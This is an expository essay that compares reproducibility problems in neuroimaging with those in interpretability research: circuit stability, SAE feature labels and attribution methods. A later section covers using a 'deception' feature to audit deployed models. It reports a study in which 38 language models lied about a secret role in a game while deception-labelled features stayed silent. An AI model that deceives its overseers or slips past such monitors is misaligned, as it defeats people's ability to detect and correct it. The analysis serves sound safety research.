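The figure of 8% power comes from a 2013 analysis by Katherine Button and colleagues. They took 48 neuroscience meta-analyses, covering 730 studies, and treated the pooled result of each meta-analysis as the true effect. They then calculated each study's power to detect that effect. *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* gives their median for neuroimaging as 8%.

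Researchers can observe the exaggeration directly by drawing small samples from a large dataset. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* did this for EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. With 30 people, power was about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant differences were more than five times as large as in the full dataset. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* found that small samples considerably overestimated both average responses to a task and correlations with personality.

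### Correlations that need thousands of people

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) examined studies that relate differences between people's brains to differences in their mental abilities or psychiatric symptoms. Such studies typically had about 25 participants. Marek and colleagues combined three datasets with about 50,000 participants in total.

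In the main analysis of 3,928 children, the median absolute correlation between a brain measure and a trait was 0.01. The top 1% of correlations were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated in separate data was 0.16. Smaller studies had often reported correlations above 0.2. But with 25 people, the 99% confidence interval extended 0.52 in each direction, so two studies of that size can easily reach opposite conclusions about the same relationship by chance.

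The sample needed to detect a small correlation r with 80% power is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / r²

where 1.96 comes from the threshold of 0.05 and 0.84 from the desired power. For r = 0.06, this gives about 2,200 people, which is also the figure that Marek and colleagues report. After a Bonferroni correction, they needed 9,500. When they split the data into halves of 1,964 people, only 25% of the correlations that were significant at 0.05 in one half were also significant in the other. In samples below 500, about 5% were.

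Marek and colleagues found that 25 people were enough to map the average organisation of the brain in a group. They still recommend small studies that scan the same people repeatedly or that change something and measure the effect. Large samples are needed to explain why people differ.

Interpretability researchers also ask both kinds of question, though this parallel is an inference. A few hundred independent prompts may be enough to show that an attention head matters on average. To find out which property of a prompt, such as its length or topic, makes the head matter more, researchers have to correlate scores with that property, and detecting a weak correlation would take thousands of prompts.

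### Getting by with fewer people

The replies to Marek and colleagues mostly accepted that correlations with single brain measures are small and looked for ways to get larger ones. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argued for models that combine many brain measures to predict a trait. Marek and colleagues' own data partly support this. Their best combined model reached a correlation of 0.39 with a cognitive score in new people, versus 0.16 for the best single measure. By the formula above, about 50 people could confirm a correlation of 0.39. But building a model takes far more data than confirming one, and Marek and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 2,000 people.

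*Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) examines how study design, including whom researchers recruit, affects replicability. If a brain measure and a trait have a fixed relationship, their correlation grows with the spread of the trait in the sample. Doubling the spread nearly doubles a small correlation and cuts the required sample size to about a quarter. But the resulting correlation describes the people recruited and overstates the correlation in the general population.

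Longer scans reduce measurement error. The datasets that Marek and colleagues used contained 6, 20 and 60 minutes of resting scans per person, and the reliability of the brain measures was 0.39, 0.48 and 0.79 respectively. The datasets also differed in age group and scanner, so scan length may not explain the whole difference. Since an observed correlation is proportional to the square root of reliability, raising reliability from 0.39 to 0.79 would increase the correlation by about 42% and halve the required sample. A correlation of 0.06 would become 0.085, which still takes more than 1,000 people to detect.

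*Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that unreliable measures shrink observed effects, while selective reporting from small samples inflates them. Both biases can occur in the same study, and a longer scan corrects only the shrinkage. Such problems have continued. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* revisited a study of personality and connections in the resting brain. It calls for caution about whole-brain testing and leaves open whether the association exists.

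### Seventy teams with the same scans

The results so far concern new data. To measure how the choice of analysis affects results, the organisers of the Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS) gave 70 research teams the same data. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* (Botvinik-Nezer, Iwanir and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment. In the scanner, 108 people decided whether to accept gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Each person saw all 256 combinations of 16 gains and 16 losses. For half of the people, the possible gains were twice as large as the possible losses. For the other half, gains and losses covered the same range.

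The teams tested nine hypotheses, each predicting that activity in a certain region would change with the size of the gain or loss. They answered yes or no to each using their usual methods, and no two teams chose the same workflow.

| Hypothesis | Teams that answered yes |
|---|---|
| Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex falls as the possible loss grows (first group) | 84% |
| Five others about gains and losses in that region or the ventral striatum | 21 to 37% |
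| Three about losses and the amygdala | 6% each |

If a share p of the teams answers yes, two teams picked at random disagree with a probability of about 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed about 50%. For the five hypotheses in the middle row, the probability is between 33 and 47%. For the amygdala, it is 11%. The teams were therefore fairly consistent where almost none of them found an effect, and much less so where the evidence was near the threshold.

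Before the results came out, researchers traded in prediction markets on the share of teams that would report a significant effect for each hypothesis. One market was for team members and the other for outsiders. Both groups overestimated how often teams would find an effect, even though the team members had analysed the data themselves.

Germani and colleagues name image smoothness and the software package as two of the main sources of the disagreement, and neither is a mistake. A later project repeated the exercise with fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp. Agreement depended on more than the choice of method, as the paper's title states: *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*.

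### What the teams agreed on

The teams also submitted unthresholded maps, which were much more alike than their answers. Of the 64 teams with usable maps, 32 had maps that correlated above 0.7 with the average map, and only three had maps below 0.2. When the organisers combined the maps, they found significant activity on which the teams converged. Taylor and colleagues complain that people cite NARPS almost entirely as evidence of disagreement, and that the agreement before thresholding has been "greatly underemphasized".

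The two findings are compatible. Correlation ignores scale, so if one team's statistics are all 30% smaller than another's, their maps correlate perfectly. But if a region peaks at 4.0 in one map and 2.8 in the other, and both teams use a threshold of 3.1, only the team with the larger statistics will answer yes. Teams can also choose different thresholds or draw a region's boundaries differently.

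Agreement between the teams' maps does not make their yes-or-no answers reliable. A normal paper reports only one team's answer, so readers cannot tell that a third of other teams would have answered differently. But NARPS shows that much of the disagreement arises in the last steps of the analysis, which discard information that the teams share.

Combining the maps is harder than it may seem, because 70 analyses of the same people are not 70 studies. Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet (2025), in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, developed methods for this and applied them to 55 of the NARPS maps. A z-score is an effect divided by its standard error. The usual way to combine K independent z-scores is to multiply their average by √K. If every pair of analyses has correlation ρ when there is no effect, the correct calculation is

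combined z = average z / √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K)

Suppose 55 analyses have an average z of 1, which is weak evidence. Treating them as independent gives a combined z of 7.4, which would be overwhelming evidence. Accounting for a correlation of 0.6 between the analyses reduces the combined z to 1.3. Someone who runs 55 attribution methods on the same prompts and counts how many agree would make the same mistake of assuming independence (this application is an inference). The method that accounts for correlation also assumes that all the analyses are acceptable, so it cannot identify one that is wrong.

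### Circuits from resampled prompts

In interpretability, Méloux and colleagues measured both kinds of instability. They found that the scores of single connections vary a good deal across prompts, then asked how much of that variation reaches the finished circuit.

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data. They drew n prompts at random with replacement from a dataset of n prompts, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and then reran the whole search for a circuit. They did this 100 times for each model and task, then calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

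| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a range of years | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Working out who receives an object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The average index is 0.56, at which two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. The range matters more than the average. The search found the same circuit every time for verb agreement in GPT-2 small, while two circuits for completing years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct typically shared only half of their edges.

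Circuits were more alike when the researchers generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than when they used bootstrap samples (0.56). They suggest that the general mechanism may be more robust than the individual edges. The gap is surprising, though, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The datasets evidently differed in other ways. On the task about receiving objects, circuits from bootstrap samples made Llama-3.2-1B give a different output from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from the new datasets. The bootstrap result therefore applies only to the datasets it was computed on, and a researcher with other prompts would need to run the bootstrap again.

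Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. They describe the figure as tentative and want the field to discuss it. Only one of the eight cases in the table would pass.

The standard is harder for small circuits to meet. If two ten-edge circuits each have one edge that the other lacks, they score 9/11, or 0.82, and pass, but two five-edge circuits with the same difference score 4/6, or 0.67, and fail. Circuits that include the entire network always score 1. Two circuits can also do the same job and still fail, as the interchangeable circuits for common and rare words did. Passing doesn't show that a circuit is correct, because a method that makes the same mistake on every sample would also pass.

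### Circuits from other settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the analysis. In one comparison, on a year-completion task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they combined scores across prompts using the median instead of the sum, and replaced a component's activity with its value from an altered prompt instead of its average. The circuits from the two analyses had a Jaccard index of 0.086.

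One circuit had 10 edges and the other 28, and only 3 of the 35 distinct edges appeared in both. The difference in size exaggerates the disagreement, because even if the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 10 of 28 edges, or 0.36. Still, 7 of the smaller circuit's 10 edges were missing from the larger. The circuits reproduced the model's output about equally well, disagreeing with it on 20% and 19% of prompts, so performance gives no reason to prefer either.

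On the task about receiving objects, two settings produced circuits that shared only one edge. That result deserves less weight because neither circuit was a good explanation. They had 6 and 9 edges and failed to match the model on 69% of prompts.

The strength of the intervention mattered too. The researchers altered prompts by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, and varied the amount of noise from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the circuits changed as the noise grew, and their overlap was most variable at around 0.2. As Méloux and colleagues note, a component that carries the effect of a small change need not carry the effect of a large one. Changing the noise level therefore changes what is being estimated, unlike switching between two methods of estimating the same quantity.

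### Thousands of analyses of one task

European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how often two competent analysts' documents would contradict each other if they used the same tool on the same model with different but defensible settings.

The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to work out who receives an object. The study varied seven choices, including how to score edges, what to replace a component's activity with, how to judge a circuit, and which prompts to sample. Every option came from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations Mahale ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the criterion and 8,279 did not.

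A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about the part of the network that did most of the work and whether the circuit was small or widely distributed. Nine different statements occurred. If n(c) of the N analyses lead to statement c, the chance that two analyses lead to different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n(c)(n(c) − 1) / (N(N − 1))

This flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that a distributed circuit performed the task mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28%, described a small circuit in the late layers.

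Much of this comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 10,000 can have a Jaccard index of at most 0.001, so the median pair's overlap of only 4% of edges is not very informative. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, which lowered the flip rate to 27.1%. That average includes the two largest sizes, at which every circuit led to the same statement. With size still part of the statement, the rate at each of the smaller sizes was between 34 and 58%.

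Random circuits of matched size flipped more often (42%) than the real ones did (27%), so the search does find something about the model.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable despite their different edges. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on an example 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits do not share a function. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a third of the circuits had only 10 edges and were about 51% accurate, hardly better than guessing between two names. Two circuits that guess will not agree beyond chance, whatever the model does. Few analysts would submit such a circuit as an explanation, so the 73% probably overstates how often careful analysts would contradict each other.

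Mahale's most useful result may be the comparison between the seven choices. Fixing the measure used to judge circuits lowered the flip rate the most, from 73.2% to 59.4%, while fixing the sample of prompts lowered it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In this study, a bootstrap over prompts would therefore have missed almost all of the instability. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned a repeat on a second model but not yet run it.

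### Scores for explanations of features

Language models can give high scores to explanations of SAE features even for random networks. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores also change with the procedure by varying the text collection, the random draw of example texts, the model that wrote the explanation and the wording of the explanation.

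They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which here is 1 if each feature always gets the same score and 0 if the score gives no information about which features are better. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives the results for the small model Pythia-160M, then the larger Apertus-8B.

| What the scoring model has to do | New draw of examples | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|
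| Predict the activity at each token (simulation) | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| Pick out the texts that activate the feature (detection) | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| Judge whether the right tokens are marked (fuzzing) | 0.35, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Label texts, to check that only the concept activates the feature (purity) | −0.01, −0.08 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording mostly did little harm, but a new draw of examples from the same collection changed the ranking of features almost completely. For three of the four measures, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would. The averages did not show this, since the mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

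Researchers often use these scores to compare types of SAE, but the type of SAE explained at most 11% of the variance. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between published SAEs may come from the scoring procedure, though they tested only one scoring model and one layer per network. A low intraclass correlation can also mean that the features in the sample were about equally easy to explain.

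Averaging over several draws would help with some of the measures. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of ρ, the average of k draws has

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Detection on Pythia-160M has a ρ of 0.18, so it would need about 14 draws to reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. Simulation has a ρ of about zero, so no realistic number of draws would be enough.

### Stable scores behind unstable lists

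A defender of circuits could reply that these comparisons repeat the mistake people make with NARPS, which is to treat differences caused by the cut-off as differences in the underlying scores. Perhaps the edge scores are stable and only the lists differ. Méloux and colleagues allow for something like this when they say an importance-weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

Edge scores can be reliable even if the top edges from two repeats of a study have a Jaccard index of only 0.37. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.9 between the repeats. The top 1% of edges in one repeat would then include only about 54% of the top 1% in the other, which gives that index. A Jaccard index of 0.8 would require a correlation above 0.99. Real scores often include a few very large values, which would make the top of the list more stable than this.

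There is also some evidence that circuits share a core of edges. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for completing years in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges ever appeared in a circuit, so the circuits clearly came from the same small part of the network. Of those edges, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, but only a handful appeared in more than 80%. Haklay and colleagues' list of top edges also changed little when only the sample of prompts changed.

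Cutting explanation scores into lists does not explain their instability, because Van der Ben and colleagues examined the scores before this step and found that most were unstable under a new draw. It also doesn't fully explain Mahale's results. Swapping a few borderline edges should affect a statement about which layers perform the computation less than it affects a list of edges, yet the statements still flipped among circuits of equal size.

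The researcher can test directly how much edge scores change by correlating the complete tables of scores across resamples and across methods, as the NARPS organisers did with their maps. The researcher should also correlate the scores of the highest-scoring edges alone. Most edges score near zero in any analysis, so a correlation over all 32,491 could be high even if the analyses disagreed about the few that matter.

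### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Another response to instability is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this for changes in the data:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p.
2. Search for a circuit in what remains.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
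4. Keep a component if it is included in more than a share τ of the runs, reject it if it is left out in more than that share, and otherwise make no decision. Components without a decision stay out of the circuit.

The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the decisions would stay the same after any r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

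The formula follows from the probability, p^r, that the deletions remove all r changed examples. When they do, the remaining examples are the same as they would have been without the changes. The changes can therefore alter a component's share of the runs by at most 1 − p^r. A component whose share starts above τ stays above one half as long as p^r is at least 1.5 − τ.

With the settings Anani and colleagues used for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers changing one example. With the same τ, their largest reported radius, 59, would require deleting 99% of the examples in every run. This only works if the dataset is large enough for the remaining 1% to yield a circuit.

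In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones on three tasks and had 38 to 75% fewer edges. On photographs, they were smaller and more accurate. On one difficult set of images, their accuracy was 94%, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. But each circuit was tested only on images of the one class it was meant to recognise, so a circuit that always output that class would score 100%. A circuit that is so much more accurate than the full network is also not reproducing what the network does.

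The guarantee does not cover changes to the analysis. A researcher who scores edges differently may get a different certified circuit with an equally valid guarantee. Anani and colleagues tend to regard the components without a decision as spurious, and their pictures support this in some cases. For the class "digital watch", many of these components responded to hands and wrists. But I infer that redundancy can also leave components without a decision. Suppose a network has two interchangeable routes to an answer, and the search picks one of them in half of the runs and the other in the rest. Neither is picked in close to 95% of runs, so the certified circuit leaves out both, although the network needs at least one.

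## From a location on the map to a claim about function

A pooled map can be stable, correctly thresholded and measured on fresh data, and still show only where something happened. Researchers usually want to infer what the activity means, for example that volunteers felt rewarded because a brain region was active, or that a model is deceiving someone because an SAE feature is active. This inference requires evidence about when else the same region or feature becomes active.

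### Reverse inference

An fMRI experiment shows that a region becomes active when people do a certain task. Reverse inference goes the other way, from activity in the region to a mental process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, wrote that nearly every neuroimaging paper did this, including his own. In one of his examples, researchers who scanned rats found more activity in the striatum during the suckling of pups than after a dose of cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. The striatum responds to rewards, but the conclusion is certain only if the striatum responds to nothing else.

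Activity can still be evidence for a process without proving it. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

P(process) is the prior, the probability that the process was taking place before anyone looked at the scan. P(activity) is how often the region is active overall, with or without the process. An equivalent form uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

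odds after seeing activity = odds before × P(activity | process) / P(activity | no process)

The last ratio, the Bayes factor, measures how selective the region is. If a region is active in 80% of memory tasks and 80% of all other tasks, the factor is 1, and the region's activity is not evidence for or against memory being involved.

Poldrack calculated the factor for Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe where researchers often take activity as a sign of language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide.

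| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is 19.1 / 8.5, or about 2.3. Someone who gave language a 50% chance of being involved should raise that to 69% after seeing activity there. By convention, a factor below 3 counts as weak evidence. More than half of the active comparisons in the table came from studies that were not about language.

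The factor rose to 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and fell to 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. In a common atlas, Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, which is too much tissue to be very selective. The database's categories were also broad. "Language" covers reading, speaking and grammar, and a region could be selective for one of them but not for the whole category.

### Estimating selectivity from thousands of studies

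Larger databases seemed to offer better estimates. Neurosynth collects activity coordinates from over 11,000 fMRI studies, along with the words those studies use. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used it in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain* to study a region that researchers had linked to pain, conflict, attention and several other things. They concluded that pain best described the region's function.

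Neurosynth's creator disagreed. Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, accepted that parts of the region respond more often in pain studies than in many others, but gave several reasons why this does not make the region selective:

- Lieberman and Eisenberger ranked terms by z-score, which grows with the number of studies as well as the strength of the association, and researchers have studied pain a great deal.
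- Neurosynth counts words in abstracts, and a word is only a rough sign of what went on in people's heads. (Its roughly 3,000 terms include "relied" and "greater extent", according to *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile*.)
- Pain is easy to produce in a scanner, whereas pictures meant to cause fear or disgust have mild effects. A region that served pain and emotion equally would still light up more often in pain studies.

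The two sides also used different priors. Neurosynth sets the prior for every term to 50%. With that prior, Yarkoni found a probability of 82% for "pain" and 86% for "experiencing" at one point in the region. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2016), in *Pain in the ACC?*, instead read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity near one of the supposedly pain-selective points. Only 12% were about pain, while half of the studies of the wider region were about cognition.

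Those two percentages can both be right, though they come from different points in the region. A probability of 82% with even prior odds means a Bayes factor of about 4.6. If, for illustration, 3% of all studies were about pain, the same factor would give a probability of 12%. In *Reply to Wager et al.: Pain and the dACC*, Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) argued for "fair priors". Equal priors have a rationale, since the number of pain studies in a database reflects researchers' interests and not how the brain works. They are suitable for comparing how strongly activity points to different processes. But judging from activity in a new scan whether someone is in pain requires the actual prior for that situation.

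### What a "deception" feature tells an auditor

SAE features are the counterpart of very small brain regions, and researchers hope that they are correspondingly selective. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" fires in 80% of deceptive transcripts and 10% of honest ones. Its Bayes factor is 8, much better than that of Broca's area. Now suppose an auditor runs it on 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are deceptive. It fires on 80 of the 100 deceptive transcripts and on 990 of the 9,900 honest ones, so a firing means deception in

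80 / (80 + 990) = 7.5%

of cases. The answer depends heavily on how common deception is.

| Share of transcripts that are deceptive | Chance that a firing means deception |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

A researcher who tests the feature on equal numbers of deceptive and honest transcripts gets the 89% in the top row, which would be badly misleading for a deployed model that seldom deceives. If only 1% of transcripts are deceptive, the feature could fire on no more than 0.8% of honest transcripts for half of its firings to be on deceptive ones. The feature may still be useful, because an auditor who read the 1,070 flagged transcripts would find 80 of the 100 deceptive ones.

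The share of honest transcripts that trigger the feature also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which examines features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, treats very weak activations as not especially meaningful. Counting any activation above zero will probably produce more false alarms than using a higher threshold, but an auditor who uses the higher threshold will also miss more deception.

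People usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, but those texts can't show how often the feature fails to activate on similar ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this by giving a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, having it write ten similar texts, and counting how many of them activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges, who did not know which texts had failed to activate the feature, rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. Most features did well, but the test left out rare features and those that need a long context, which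 may include the ones an auditor cares about.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features with deception labels activate when a model lies. The researchers had 38 language models play a game in which a player with a secret role can win by denying it, and every model lied at least once. In the one model whose features they inspected, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, although one labelled "secrecy in interactions" fired reliably. If a feature is no more active in lies than in honest answers, its inactivity is not evidence of honesty. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials on some models. The features may respond to text about deception, such as a story about a betrayal, rather than to a model deceiving someone.

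### Why pooling does not repair a wrong label

Automatic labels are often too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was third-person singular verbs, but which responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In *SAGE* (2025), a feature labeled as being about land habitats and ecosystems actually detected the word "terrestrial". Probes have similar problems. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) discusses evidence that a probe trained to detect lies can confuse lying with negation, and fail when the wording changes from "is" to "is not".

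Suppose the "deception" feature actually detects denials, such as "I did not", and fires on every one. If 80% of deceptive transcripts and 10% of honest ones contain a denial, the feature will fire at the same rates as in the earlier example. Scoring a million transcripts instead of a thousand will give more precise estimates of those rates, but it won't correct the label. The pooled difference will be real, replicable and highly significant even though the feature doesn't detect deception.

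The mistake matters once the setting changes. In customer complaints, perhaps half of all honest transcripts contain a denial. If 1% of transcripts were deceptive, only 1.6% of those on which the feature fired would then be deceptive. The feature would also miss every lie that was not a denial, however many transcripts the auditor collected.

The researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing honest and deceptive statements, each with and without a denial, but not by collecting more of the same data. A denial detector fires equally often on honest and deceptive denials, while a deception detector fires more often on the deceptive ones.

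### A large weight where there is no signal

Another way to estimate selectivity is to train a classifier to recognise mental processes from whole-brain images. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* does this across many studies, so the classifier has to tell each process apart from many others. Researchers often want to know which voxels the classifier relied on, and may mistake its weights for a map of where the information is.

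Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this can fail. Suppose two channels record brain activity. The first contains the signal of interest, s, plus a disturbance from the heartbeat, d. The second contains only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best classifier subtracts x₂ from x₁, because x₁ − x₂ = s. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains no information about s. Four invented trials show how this works.

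| Signal s | Heartbeat d | Channel x₁ | Channel x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The second channel averages 4 whether the signal is present or absent, but without it the classifier would mistake a strong heartbeat for the signal. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. It is unrelated to what the model predicts, but it helps the model remove noise from a variable that is related.

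A suppressor can get the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the informative channel correlated with the correct answer at 0.83 and the uninformative channel at 0.04. The best linear classifier raised the correlation to 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

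For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each channel reflects the signal. With a single output ŝ, the entry for channel i is

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In the heartbeat example, ŝ equals s. The first channel gets 1 and the second gets 0, because the heartbeat is unrelated to the signal.

Attribution methods inherit the problem. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and most versions of SHAP among the popular methods that give importance to suppressors. Pooling doesn't help. Gradient times input gives the four trials an average of 4.5 for the first channel and −4 for the second, so the pooled map has two strong spots, only one of which contains the signal. Comparing trials with and without the signal does help here, since the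 average for the second channel is −4 in both. (The calculation is an inference from the example, and a nonlinear network need not behave so neatly.)

Whether the attribution is wrong depends on the claim. The second sensor's large weight correctly indicates that the classifier would fail if that sensor broke. It is wrong only as a map of where the information is. The distinction matters when an auditor checks whether a model discriminates by age. In an example from the 2024 paper, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and blood pressure normally varies with age. A good model may give age a large weight to correct the blood pressure reading. A confounder, such as a watermark that happens to accompany one class of image, can get an equally large weight because it does predict the answer in the training data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*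 (2023) points out that attribution methods do not distinguish the two cases.

### What intervention adds

Interpretability researchers can answer much of this by intervening on a network directly instead of relying on reverse inference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes three causal tests. A feature is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour, and specific if changing it doesn't affect other behaviours.

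These tests can show that a label is wrong even when a correlation would support it. DeLeeuw and colleagues turned features with deception labels up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying about its role. As a comparison, they turned down a feature labelled "bananas", and the model stopped mentioning bananas. Because the method worked on bananas, its failure on deception is more informative.

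A specificity test would identify the feature as a denial detector rather than a lie detector. Suppressing it might well reduce lying, because the model would become less able to deny anything, and a researcher who measured only lies would take this as confirmation of the label. Checking honest denials as well would show that they also disappear.

Intervention does not remove the ambiguity about suppressors. In the first trial of the heartbeat example, replacing x₂ = 2 with 6 while leaving x₁ at 3 lowers the output from 1 to −3, so patching gives the second channel a large score. The classifier does depend on that channel, but the score is not evidence that the channel contains the signal. The intervention also creates a combination of values that never occurs in the data. A stronger heartbeat would have raised both channels and left the output at 1.

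Different interventions can also lead to different conclusions about the same feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial network whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 true features had a close match in the dictionary that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained one. Removing such a unit has no effect because it is already inactive, but in some cases steering with it still changed the matching output strongly and selectively. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't prove that the same feature would work as a monitor. In GPT-2 small, one of seven matched features was inert, but seven features are too few to estimate a rate.

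### What intervention leaves open

A component can matter even if removing it changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for the one a researcher has disabled. If two attention heads can each supply the answer, disabling either alone has no effect, so both score near zero in a pooled map of single-head effects. Averaging over more prompts makes those scores more precise but doesn't reveal that the heads matter.

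Disabling both heads at once would reveal them, but the researcher has to know which two to try. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. A component with a low necessity score may therefore do nothing, or it may have a backup. Testing whether the component is sufficient by itself can help distinguish these cases.

Success can also be ambiguous. Suppose a researcher believes that a network adds 2 + 3 + 4 by first computing 2 + 3 and storing the result in a certain place. In an interchange intervention, the researcher copies the activity at that place from a run on 6 + 1 + 4 into the run on 2 + 3 + 4, and expects the answer to change from 9 to 11. The share of correct predictions over many pairs of inputs measures how well the hypothesis fits. This test is stricter than disabling a component because the researcher has to predict the new answer,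 not just that something will break.

Yet two incompatible hypotheses can both score highly. In this example, activity that represented the first two numbers separately would also change the answer to 11. To tell the hypotheses apart, the researcher could try to replace only the 2, which should be possible if the network stores the numbers separately but not if it keeps only their sum. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that if the translation between a hypothesis and a network's activity is flexible enough, the hypothesis can score well even when the network does not work that way.

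## What neuroimaging reformed and what the reforms achieved

Neuroscientists began responding to these problems well over a decade ago, so there is now some record of which remedies they adopted and whether those remedies worked. In 2017, *Scanning the horizon*, by Poldrack, Baker and colleagues, set out a programme for the whole field and ended with a sketch of the "neuroimaging paper of the future". For such a paper, researchers would choose the sample size with a power calculation, register their analysis plan in advance, check exploratory findings on data they had not yet examined, and publish their code, raw data and unthresholded maps.

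It is fairly easy to tell whether researchers adopted a reform, but much harder to tell whether it made their results more accurate.

### Corrections and stricter thresholds

Several surveys have counted fMRI papers that did not correct for multiple testing. Yeung compares a new count with earlier ones by Carp (2012), by Guo, Parlar and colleagues (2014) and by Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014). Poldrack and colleagues made another count for their own paper.

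| Survey | Papers | Years of publication | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carp | 241 | 2007–2012 | 41% |
| Guo, Parlar and colleagues | 100 | 2010–2011 | 19% |
| Woo, Krishnan and Wager | 814 | 2010–2011 | 6% |
| Poldrack and colleagues | 65 | about 2016 | 5% |
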